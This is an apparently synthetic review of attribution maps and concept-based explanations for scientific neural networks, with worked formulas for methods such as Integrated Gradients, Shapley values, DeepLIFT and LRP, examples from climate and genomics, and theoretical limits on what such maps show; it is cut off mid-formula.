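# Attribution maps and concept-based explanation in scientific machine learning: what they reveal and where they mislead

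## What scientists ask of an explanation

Explainable machine learning is the study of how trained models arrive at their outputs. In the sciences, the model is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through successive layers of simple arithmetic, using many adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, researchers give it many examples with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to those answers. The weights then stay fixed, and the network can process new inputs.

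These networks range from small to very large. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, 2019) describes a small one, with two inner layers of eight units each, trained to tell from a map of sea-surface temperatures whether the tropical Pacific was in its warm phase (El Niño) or cold phase (La Niña). *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large one, which takes in a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 tracks of laboratory measurements on human cells, including gene activity and the places where proteins can reach the DNA.

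Anyone with a copy of a network can read its weights, but the weights explain very little. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary researcher who wants to know how pupils' Portuguese grades relate to their mathematics grades. Her first model is a straight line, and its slope means that the predicted mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each extra point in Portuguese. She then trains a three-layer network on everything in the pupils' records. Its mean squared error on held-out pupils is 8.9, against 16.0 for the line, but no single weight in it represents anything about pupils. Explanation methods are meant to recover some of the interpretability that the line had.

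### Maps and concepts

A feature is one element of a model's input, such as a pixel, a grid point, an atom or a DNA base. An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heatmap) gives each feature of one input a score meant to show how much it mattered to the output. Depending on the method, a high score can mean that a slight change in the feature would change the output a lot, or that the feature accounts for a large share of the output.

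Toms computed such maps for the El Niño network, which classified all 168 of its test months correctly. The high scores form a patch in the tropical Pacific. Each input has its own map, and the patch's position varies between maps. The scores peaked in the eastern Pacific for the 1998 El Niño, whose warming was there, and in the central Pacific for the 1987 El Niño. Temperature anomalies of similar size in the western Pacific, which are not part of El Niño, scored low.

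Climatologists already knew all this, which is why Toms chose the problem. It is harder to say what in today's ocean leads to an El Niño next year. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, trained networks on simulated data to forecast El Niño ten months ahead. The networks take 2,162 inputs: surface temperature, two components of the ocean current and the depth of the thermocline (the boundary between warm upper water and cold deep water) at 540 grid points, plus two numbers for the time of year. For one extreme event, the map at ten months' lead had positive scores for thermocline depth along the equator and negative ones in the southeastern Pacific. At one month's lead, surface temperature accounted for 89.4% of the map's sum of squared scores.

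When the input is DNA, the features are the bases A, C, G and T in the sequence. Biologists usually draw the map as a sequence logo, a row of letters in which each letter's height shows its score. One way to compute the scores is to replace each base in turn with each of the other three, run the model again, and record how much the output changes. When Avsec and colleagues did this around one segment of the gene *U2SURP*, the tall letters formed recognisable signals for splicing, the step in which a cell cuts unused stretches out of its RNA.

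Specialists, however, reason in domain concepts, units that their field already names and uses, rather than in grid points or single letters. Examples include a motif (a short DNA pattern that a protein binds), a type of lesion, and an atmospheric river (a long, narrow band of moist air). A concept-based explanation uses such terms. For the El Niño forecast, it might be that the equatorial Pacific is "recharged", meaning it holds an unusual store of warm water. That idea comes from an established theory of how El Niño builds up. Hui and colleagues arrived at it themselves by comparing the map with the theory, whereas a concept-based method would output the term itself.

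*Example-Based Concept Analysis Framework for Deep Weather Forecast Models* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses weather mechanisms to explain the forecasts of a model that predicts rain over Korea up to six hours ahead from radar images. A heatmap of one forecast would shade parts of the radar picture. Kim and colleagues instead used meteorologists' own reports to label past rain systems by mechanism (frontal, orographic, convergence and so on), then trained a small classifier for each label on the network's internal activity. For a new forecast, the user sees a list of mechanisms with probabilities and three past cases that the network processed similarly. The framework identified one summer storm, a long east–west band of heavy rain, as a stationary front at the edge of the North Pacific High.

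The two families overlap. In genomics, a concept-based explanation is often built from attribution maps. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, describe the standard tool, TF-MoDISco, which collects high-scoring stretches from many maps and groups similar ones into motifs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, list stopping before such a step as a common pitfall, because scores on bases or pixels have no biological meaning until someone interprets them. Other methods search for concepts inside the network. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports finding an internal unit that becomes active where atmospheric rivers occur, but none for atmospheric blocking, an equally familiar weather pattern.

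### Three aims

*Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019) repeats four reasons from earlier work for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to gain control, to improve models and to discover new knowledge. For weighing evidence, it is more useful to divide the reasons by what would count as success.

Some scientists want an explanation to help them check a model for faults. They suspect that the model gets right answers for bad reasons, and the explanation succeeds if it leads to a fault that others can confirm. Another aim is to understand the model, which requires a description that is true of the network, whether or not nature works that way. The most ambitious aim is to learn about the phenomenon being modeled, such as the ocean, a cell or a disease, which requires a conclusion that holds in the real world.

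Freiesleben and colleagues group the first two as "model audit" and insist on separating them from inference about the world, because audit and inference require opposite attitudes. An auditor distrusts the model and judges it against an external standard, whereas a scientist must trust a model to learn from it, and in their view should do so only after several rounds of auditing. They blame much of the disagreement over explanation methods on confusion between audit and inference.

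Toms observed in 2019 that geoscientists mostly used explanations to confirm that a network was right for reasons they already accepted, and proposed that the explanation could itself be the scientific result. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2020) takes the same approach. It uses a heatmap method to find out what makes air temperature predictable weeks ahead, which demands much more of the method than debugging and gaining trust, the main uses computer scientists had for it. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a hierarchy of explanations suited to different questions, and argues that models have almost no scientific value if nobody can even partly understand them or check them against prior knowledge. That seems too strong, because prediction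 is itself one of the aims of science.

A genomics study shows that an explanation can serve one of these aims without serving another. In *ChromBPNet*, Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025) trained networks on data from ATAC-seq, a laboratory method for finding where DNA is open to proteins. An enzyme, Tn5, cuts DNA where it can reach it and inserts short artificial pieces of DNA at the cuts. Sequencing then counts the insertions at each base. From the DNA sequence, the networks predicted the total number of insertions in a region and how they would spread across it. They predicted both well, and their accuracy on the spread came close to the agreement between replicate measurements. Maps for the total highlighted motifs of known proteins such as CTCF and SP1. Maps for the spread also gave high scores to many bases that matched no known motif, and when the team grouped these into patterns,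 the leading ones resembled the sequence that Tn5 tends to cut.

That map was useful as a check on the model because it exposed a contaminant in the data. The team responded by training a separate network on closed stretches of DNA to learn the enzyme's preferences, so that they could separate them from the biology. The same map would mislead a biologist who used it to explain how cells regulate their genes, because its high-scoring bases reflect the enzyme's preferences, not binding sites. Yet the map seems to have described the network accurately, since those preferences do help to predict where the enzyme's insertions fall.

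### From phenomenon to model to explanation

Two terms help to say what went wrong. Reliability is how well a model's predictions match what happens in the world. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, set them out as two links in a chain:

**phenomenon ← model ← explanation**

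Faithfulness is how well the explanation approximates the model, and reliability is how well the model approximates the phenomenon. In the Tn5 case both looked sound, but the network was closely tracking the output of an assay, which mixes the effects of the cell and the enzyme. Oh and Jin argue that the difficulty is general, and that even perfect faithfulness and reliability would not show whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

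Reliable predictions do not show which features a model uses. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) tests this on networks that predict whether a given protein binds a stretch of DNA. If such a network depended on the protein's motif, random DNA should score low. But for the protein TBP, a random sequence scored 0.983, while positives averaged 0.745. For SP1, the random sequence scored 0.946 and positives averaged 0.917. A model can do well on a task like this from the overall mix of DNA letters alone. If it does, the motif's absence from an attribution map is not an error in the map, because the model was not using the motif.

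The same example shows why faithfulness is hard to measure. Chen and colleagues define it as agreement with the model's mechanisms, but they also recommend assessing it against real data or expert knowledge, such as lists of known motifs. Oh and Jin point out that this comparison tests the explanation only if we assume the model already tracks the phenomenon. If an attribution map disagrees with a list of motifs, the map may misrepresent the model, or the model may not track the phenomenon.

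### The claim and the evidence that bears on it

For a scientist, an explanation is actionable if it names something they can measure, alter or look for in new data. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for work on explaining models whose findings guide decisions that people would not otherwise have made, towards a goal outside the study of explanations. It grades such work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well anyone has tested that the action helps. The paper also holds that explanations need to be translated into meaningful concepts. In its example, a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant signs and gets little from a list of active pixels.

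Together, these ideas make the testable claim that explanations serve science best when they name actionable domain concepts rather than stopping at pixels or bases. Orgad and colleagues argue for this in a position paper, and the radiologist example makes it plausible, but naming a concept and being actionable are separate properties. The El Niño map is an unnamed pattern over grid points, yet Hui and colleagues could act on it. When they nudged a simplified physical model of the tropical Pacific along the pattern, a strong event generally followed ten months later; nudging it the opposite way could prevent one. An internal unit that responds to atmospheric rivers can be named, but by itself it gives a forecaster nothing new to do.

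Explanations limited to concepts that scientists have already named can also miss unexpected patterns. The negative scores in the southeastern Pacific, for example, go beyond the simplest version of the recharge theory, and a method restricted to concepts that oceanographers had listed in advance could well have missed them. Hui and colleagues treat these scores as a hypothesis and warn that they may be a quirk of the simulation.

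No single kind of study can settle the claim. Researchers can prove that a certain kind of score cannot be used to answer a certain question, whatever the model, but such a proof doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice. Controlled experiments and synthetic problems give evidence about faithfulness. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant a false clue in the training data or scramble a network's weights and see whether the explanation changes. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (2021) uses a synthetic problem, in which a made-up function replaces the climate system and turns fields of sea temperature into a regional climate value. Because the function is known, so is the correct map, and researchers can score each method's map against it. Synthetic problems are less realistic, however, and Chen and colleagues doubt that synthetic data capture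 the complexity of real biological processes.

Comparing explanations with expert annotations uses real data again, but when the two disagree, it is again unclear which link has failed. Case reports can show that an explanation led to an action and then to a confirmed result. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tend to publish the examples in which the explanation agreed with known biology, as Chen and colleagues complain of their own field.

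Surveys record what scientists and clinicians want, or think they would use, which may differ from what helps them. The most direct test of what helps is a user study in which some participants see attribution maps and others see concept-based explanations for the same predictions, and researchers count how many decisions each group gets right.

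## How attribution maps are computed

To compute an attribution map, a researcher needs a trained network, one input and a single number from the network's output, such as a predicted temperature. In the formulas below, f is the function the network computes, x is the input, with features x₁, x₂ and so on, and f(x) is the number to explain. Many methods also need a baseline x′, a reference input to compare x with.

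The scores can measure either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly. Contribution is the share of the output, relative to the baseline, that a method credits to the feature. For example, the line that predicts mathematics grades from Portuguese grades has a slope of 0.77, so its sensitivity is 0.77 for every pupil. For a pupil with 15 points in Portuguese, the contribution is 0.77 × 15 = 11.55 points against a baseline of 0, but 0.77 × (15 − 10) = 3.85 points against a baseline of 10. In a neural network, the slope also changes from one input to the next, and attribution methods differ largely in how they handle this.

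### Scores from the input itself

A small made-up function is enough to show most of the differences. Suppose that a stretch of DNA has two binding sites for the same protein, and that either site alone can switch a gene fully on. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strengths of the two sites, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact), and let the gene's activity be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1).

Activity is 0 with no sites and 1 with either or both. The task is to explain the output when both sites are present, (1, 1), using the input with neither, (0, 0), as the baseline. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used a network of this kind to show how some methods miss features that matter.

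The simplest score is the **gradient**, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

scoreᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x.

A gradient map measures only how sensitive the model's output is to a slight change in each feature. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the weights, so one backward pass through the network gives the whole map. However, once a feature has had its full effect, a slight change in it makes little or no difference to the output, a problem called saturation. For example, if the output depends on the sum of two features' strengths and levels off well before that sum reaches 2, both gradients are 0 at (1, 1). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example with a single feature, f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. The output climbs from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034.

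**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over m copies of the input with random noise added:

scoreᵢ = (1/m) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x + noise.

Averaging helps because gradients in deep networks can change sharply between almost identical inputs. The result still measures sensitivity, and it depends on the amount of noise. For the two binding sites, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves both scores at practically 0. With a standard deviation of 1, about a quarter of the noisy copies fall where f is not flat, and each site scores about 0.24. Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients, which loses the sign.

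**Input times gradient** turns the slope into an estimate of contribution:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This would be exactly right if the slope were constant from zero to x, as in a linear model. Here the slope at (1, 1) is 0, so both sites score 0 again.

**Occlusion** does without slopes. It removes a feature, or a patch of neighbouring features, and records how far the output falls:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by a reference value).

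Removing one site leaves the other, activity stays at 1, and the score is 0 for both. **In silico mutagenesis**, which swaps DNA bases one at a time, works in a similar way:

score of base b at position i = f(x with b at position i) − f(x).

Mutagenesis has no reference value, because it replaces each base with another real base. Its scores are therefore closer to sensitivities than to contributions, although each step is a whole mutation rather than a slight change. It is also slow, since a sequence of 1,000 bases requires 3,000 extra runs of the model. A mutation that destroys one of the two sites does not change the model's output, so it also scores 0.

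### Scores from the whole way between baseline and input

**Integrated Gradients** deals with saturation by looking at slopes along a path as well as at its end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score as

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα, with the slope evaluated at x′ + α(x − x′).

In practice, the researcher chooses a baseline, computes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the straight line from the baseline to x, averages these gradients, and multiplies each feature's average by that feature's change from the baseline to x. For the binding sites, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both sites strengthen together. Each gradient is 1 until the sites reach half strength, then 0 because f is flat. The average gradient is 0.5 and each feature changes by 1, so each site scores 0.5.

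These scores add up to 1, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). In general, the scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule. Over any short stretch of the path, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times its step, and adding up these changes gives the whole difference. A computer uses a finite number of steps, so the sum is slightly off, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking it and adding steps if necessary. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

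Completeness gives the scores the same units as the output. If the output is in degrees, a score of −0.2 means that the method attributes a 0.2-degree decrease in the prediction to that feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness grounds the size and sign of a score. It also allows scores to be summed over groups of features. For one molecule that a network had classed as active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

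**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In attribution the features are the players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in a set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The score of feature i is

scoreᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The same quantity has a simpler description: add the features one at a time, record how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all possible orders. If site 1 comes first, it raises activity from 0 to 1 and site 2 adds nothing. If site 2 comes first, the reverse happens. Each site averages 0.5.

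Each order of arrival is also a path from the baseline to the input, but it follows the edges of the square instead of the diagonal. Every path gives the same total, but the split between features depends on the path. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree on the binding sites and disagree elsewhere. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give 0.5 to each feature because the output is zero unless both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

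Computing exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every possible set of features. Twenty features make about a million sets, and a climate map has thousands of features. The calculation also depends on how absent features are represented. One option is to set them to their baseline values. If neighbouring grid points always warm together, this produces maps unlike any in the training data, with a warm point in a cold sea. The alternative is to average over values that are plausible given the features that are present, but this can credit a feature that the network does not use because it is correlated with one that the network does use. The two options agree when the features are independent, but features in scientific data seldom are.

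### Rules that work backwards through the layers

Several methods get contributions from a single backward pass. **DeepLIFT**, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, first runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records every unit's value each time. For each connection it then computes a multiplier, the contribution divided by the change in the feature or unit:

multiplier = contribution of Δx to Δy / Δx,

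where Δ means the difference from the baseline run. Where a layer only adds up weighted inputs, the multiplier is the weight. Where a unit bends its input, the usual rule, named Rescale, sets the multiplier to the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Multiplying along each route from the output back to a feature, and adding up the routes, gives the feature's overall multiplier. The last step is to multiply by Δxᵢ.

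For all the strengths considered here, the binding-site function equals a network with one hidden unit, h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and output 1 − h. The hidden unit is a ReLU, a very common building block that passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. At the baseline, the unit's input and output are both 1. At (1, 1), its input is −1 and its output is 0. The input has changed by −2 and the output by −1, so the multiplier is 0.5. Multiplying this by the weights on either side of the unit, both −1, gives each site 0.5. The unit's gradient at (1, 1), by contrast, is 0, so no gradient passes back to the sites.

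DeepLIFT also avoids a sudden jump that affects input times gradient. For example, suppose a ReLU outputs 0 until its input x exceeds 10. As x passes 10, the output starts to rise from 0, but input times gradient jumps from 0 to just over 10. DeepLIFT credits x only with the small rise in output. Its Rescale rule errs on min(x₁, x₂) by crediting the whole output to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately and, in this case, credits each input with half the output.

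**Deep SHAP** applies the same backward procedure to Shapley values. It computes them for small components of the network, where there are few inputs to combine, converts them into multipliers, and passes these back layer by layer to the features. Users can supply several baselines and average the results. Because the result is assembled from the values for separate components, it only approximates the Shapley values of the whole network.

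**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output f(x) itself, calls it "relevance", and shares it out backwards. Let zᵢⱼ be what unit i feeds into unit j of the next layer (its value times the weight between them), and zⱼ the total input to j, including a constant, the bias. The z-rule shares relevance in proportion:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to 0 and the scores can become enormous. The alpha-beta rule prevents this by treating positive parts (⁺) and negative parts (⁻) separately:

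Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻ ) Rⱼ.

Geoscientists commonly set α = 1 and β = 0, which leaves only the ratio of positive parts. This ratio is never negative, so each unit's score takes the sign of the scores above it, starting from the output. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* points out that a positive prediction therefore gives a map with no negative scores, even if some features lowered the prediction.

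In the binding-site network, the z-rule gives both sites 0. The output is 1 − h with h = 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and none reaches the sites. Input times gradient gives the same result because the two methods are equivalent in networks built from ReLUs. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proves conditions under which four gradient-based methods match or approximate one another. Two maps may therefore agree only because their methods perform the same calculation.

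The backward rules have their own drawback, because their maps can depend partly on how a network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that return the same output for every input but are wired differently. Integrated Gradients gave both networks the same scores, but DeepLIFT and LRP did not.

**Grad-CAM** works only partway back. It is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image; each filter k in a layer produces a grid Aᵏ that shows where it responded. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, averages the gradient of the output over each grid to get a weight wₖ, and adds up the weighted grids:

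map = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ), with wₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aᵏ over all positions.

The user then enlarges this coarse map to the size of the image. The method resembles input times gradient, but uses a late layer of the network in place of the input. Its scores do not add up to the output, and the max(0, …) removes regions that count against the prediction.

| Method | What a score measures | Baseline | Scores add up to f(x) − f(x′)? | Scores for the two sites |
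|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity | None | No | 0, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity, averaged nearby | None | No | About 0, 0 with little noise |
| In silico mutagenesis | Effect of one mutation | None | No | 0, 0 |
| Occlusion | Contribution, by removal | Replacement value | No | 0, 0 |
| Input times gradient | Contribution, from one slope | Zero, built in | Only in linear models | 0, 0 |
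| LRP, z-rule | Contribution | Zero, built in | Only if the biases' share counts | 0, 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale), Deep SHAP | Contribution | User's choice | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Contribution | User's choice | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | Contribution | User's choice | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | Weight of a region in a late layer | None | No | Not applicable |

### What the zeros and the halves mean

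Both sets of answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The gradient shows that activity would not change if one site became slightly weaker. Occlusion and mutagenesis show that activity would not change if one site disappeared while the other stayed. Integrated Gradients divides up the rise in activity as both sites grow together from nothing, and Shapley values give the average gain from adding a site when the order is random. Both of these methods attribute half of the rise to each site.

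Either map could mislead a biologist planning an experiment. The biologist might conclude from the zeros that the sites do nothing, although deleting both would switch the gene off. Someone working from the halves might expect deleting one site to halve the gene's activity, but the activity would not change.

Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 also don't show how the sites work together. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂, which in this setting would describe a gene that needs both sites. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values again give 0.5 and 0.5, as they do for two sites that can replace each other. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases, since it gives 1 and 1 when the gene needs both sites, but those scores add up to 2, twice the activity to be explained. Finding out whether sites are redundant or cooperate requires changing them together, and Nagai and colleagues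 describe a form of mutagenesis that changes sites in pairs.

### One prediction, four baselines

Contributions depend on the baseline as much as on the method. If the baseline for x₁x₂ is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to the first site and 1 to the second. The network and its input are unchanged, but now only the second site differs from the baseline, so it receives the entire contribution.

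Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed what this does to a climate map. They used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from one climate model. All 80 had the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences, but each had its own random weather and El Niños. From one simulation's map of yearly mean air temperature, with 10,512 grid points, a small network with inner layers of eight and five units predicted the global mean temperature averaged over all the simulations. To do that, it had to separate the warming common to all of them from natural variation. Its mean error on the ten simulations kept for testing was about 0.07°C.

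Given the 2022 map from one simulation, the network predicted 15.4°C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction against four baselines, using Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP.

| Baseline map | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | About 0°C | +15.4°C | The broad belt from 55°S to 55°N, and parts of Antarctica |
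| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a zero baseline, the map explains why the planet is at 15.4°C rather than at freezing point. Mamalakis and colleagues take it as a sign that the network has learned that the tropics and subtropics store heat. But the high scores there may only reflect how far the tropics are from 0°C, because each score is an average slope times the distance from the baseline. A place at 0°C would score zero however the network used it. The zero point of the Celsius scale has no special meaning for the climate, and if the inputs had been in kelvin, a zero baseline would have represented a planet at absolute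 zero. The network also never saw a map of zeros in training.

The 1850–1880 baseline is more useful because the attributions then show which regions made 2022 warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas, which hardly mattered against the zero baseline, now stand out, and much of the deep tropics becomes less prominent. The polar regions score close to zero even though they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary so much naturally that they are a poor guide to the shared warming. Much the same regions stand out against a 2070–2100 baseline, but with negative signs, because the attributions now show what made 2022 cooler than the end of the century.

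The comparison with 2025 shows that the network largely ignores the natural swing between El Niño and La Niña. In this simulation, the swing produced a strong temperature pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific in 2025. The two input maps therefore differed sharply there, but the scores were small. The network had apparently learned that the swing carries little information about the common warming. A zero baseline would not have revealed this.

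With the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps, probably because the network was small and the task nearly linear. The study therefore clearly shows the baseline's effect, but it doesn't show how much the choice of method would matter in a larger network.

Some methods fix the baseline implicitly. Input times gradient and the standard forms of LRP always use zero, as does occlusion when it replaces features with zeros. Whether zero is a sensible baseline depends on the data. If the inputs are departures from the average climate, zero naturally represents average conditions. In a photograph, zero means black, so a black object can get a score of zero even if the network recognises it. In DNA, most networks represent each position by four numbers, 1 for the base present and 0 for the other three, so four zeros mean no base. Shrikumar and colleagues used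 either the average frequencies of the four bases or several shuffled copies of the sequence as their DNA baseline. Gradients for DNA also include changes that correspond to no real mutation, which adds noise that a statistical correction can reduce.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero. This suits a classifier, where the question is why the network detected a particular object rather than nothing. When a network predicts a quantity such as temperature, Mamalakis and colleagues argue that no single baseline is right and scientists should choose one that matches their question.

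### What a paper has to report

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by five choices that cannot be seen in a finished map: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, how inputs are altered, and the rule for passing scores back through the layers. They use these choices to derive a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution maps. The checklist is their own proposal, not an agreed standard, but most of its items correspond to something that changed the scores in the examples above.

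A paper should state the model and the exact number being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, and any processing of the scores for display. The choice of number matters because classifiers usually end by converting a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the raw score is x₁ + x₂, and the probability at the baseline (0, 0) is 0.5. At (50, 0) the probability is practically 1, so x₁ contributes 0.5. At (100, 100) it is still practically 1, but the two inputs split the increase equally, so x₁ contributes only 0.25 although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the raw score. Processing for display matters because a map of absolute values cannot show which regions lowered a prediction.

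Four more items define the calculation: what counts as an absent feature (or how inputs are altered); the path or the sampling of feature orders; the mathematical properties that hold, such as completeness; and the approximation, including the number of steps or samples and any random seeds. In an example entry of one short paragraph for Integrated Gradients on photographs, Sarpong and Commey specify a heavily blurred copy of the image as the baseline, a straight path with 200 steps, and an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps.

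Without these details, readers can't tell whether two maps disagree. If one team ran Integrated Gradients on the climate network against an 1850–1880 baseline and another ran Deep SHAP against a 2025 baseline, their maps would differ, and the methods would seem to conflict. Mamalakis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that geoscience papers typically did not discuss the baseline.

The last three items concern evidence that the map can be trusted. Sarpong and Commey ask for a test of whether the map changes when the network's weights or training labels are scrambled, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and a statement of which known failures could apply. The first seven items can be complete and correct even if the map fails all of these tests.

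## What theory says a map can and cannot tell

### Scores and what-if questions

Scientists often want to know what a model would do if the input were slightly different, and even a correct, fully documented attribution map may not tell them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large group of methods, a large positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

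The theorems cover methods that are linear as well as complete, whether the baseline is a single input or the average output over a dataset. In a linear method, if a model adds up functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values.

A model with a single feature x is enough to show how the proof works. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Each of the four models below has f(0) = 0 and consists of two straight pieces that meet at x = 0.5.

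| Model | Slope below 0.5 | Slope above 0.5 | Score at x = 1 | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 | Output falls |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | No change |
| D | −1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

Models A, B and C have the same score but respond to an increase in x in three different ways. Model D has the same slope as A near the input, yet its score is 0. The score depends on the model's output at 0 and at 1, and the function can bend in between, so the score does not determine the slope at 1. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because if a model depends on only one of them, that feature must get the same score as in the one-feature model.

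Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model combines the two. Suppose that a scientist uses the score to decide whether the output responds to a feature. Then, over all the models that the scientist might be dealing with,

lowest rate of correct detections ≤ highest rate of false alarms.

Tossing a coin makes the two rates equal, so the score is not guaranteed to do better than a guess. Nor is it guaranteed to do better than a guess at deciding whether to raise or lower a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the risk with a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

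The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously over a range around its present value and that the baseline lies outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models include simple bent functions like those in the table. ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the methods give the right answer for them. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, so DNA, with four bases, is a borderline case.

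The theorem describes the worst case. It covers every function a network could represent, but training produces only some of them, and attribution may work much better on those. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each. They compared what the scores implied with the effect of varying the features directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the five tabular datasets, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing. The image test was severe, however, because it treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas scientists usually interpret whole regions.

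*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how well behaved a model has to be for its explanations to be informative. An explanation is informative if it narrows the set of models that could have produced the prediction to a less complex set. Even a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the slope at one point implies nothing about the slope a short distance away. It becomes informative if the model's slopes and curvature are known to be small. SHAP values are likewise uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. A researcher can also show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Researchers can therefore defend an explanation by arguing that a particular network is well behaved, but they need evidence that it is.

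Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then putting it to the model directly. To find out whether the output responds to a feature, a researcher can change the feature repeatedly and run the model each time. If the slope never exceeds L, then n random changes within a range δ will detect a response of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

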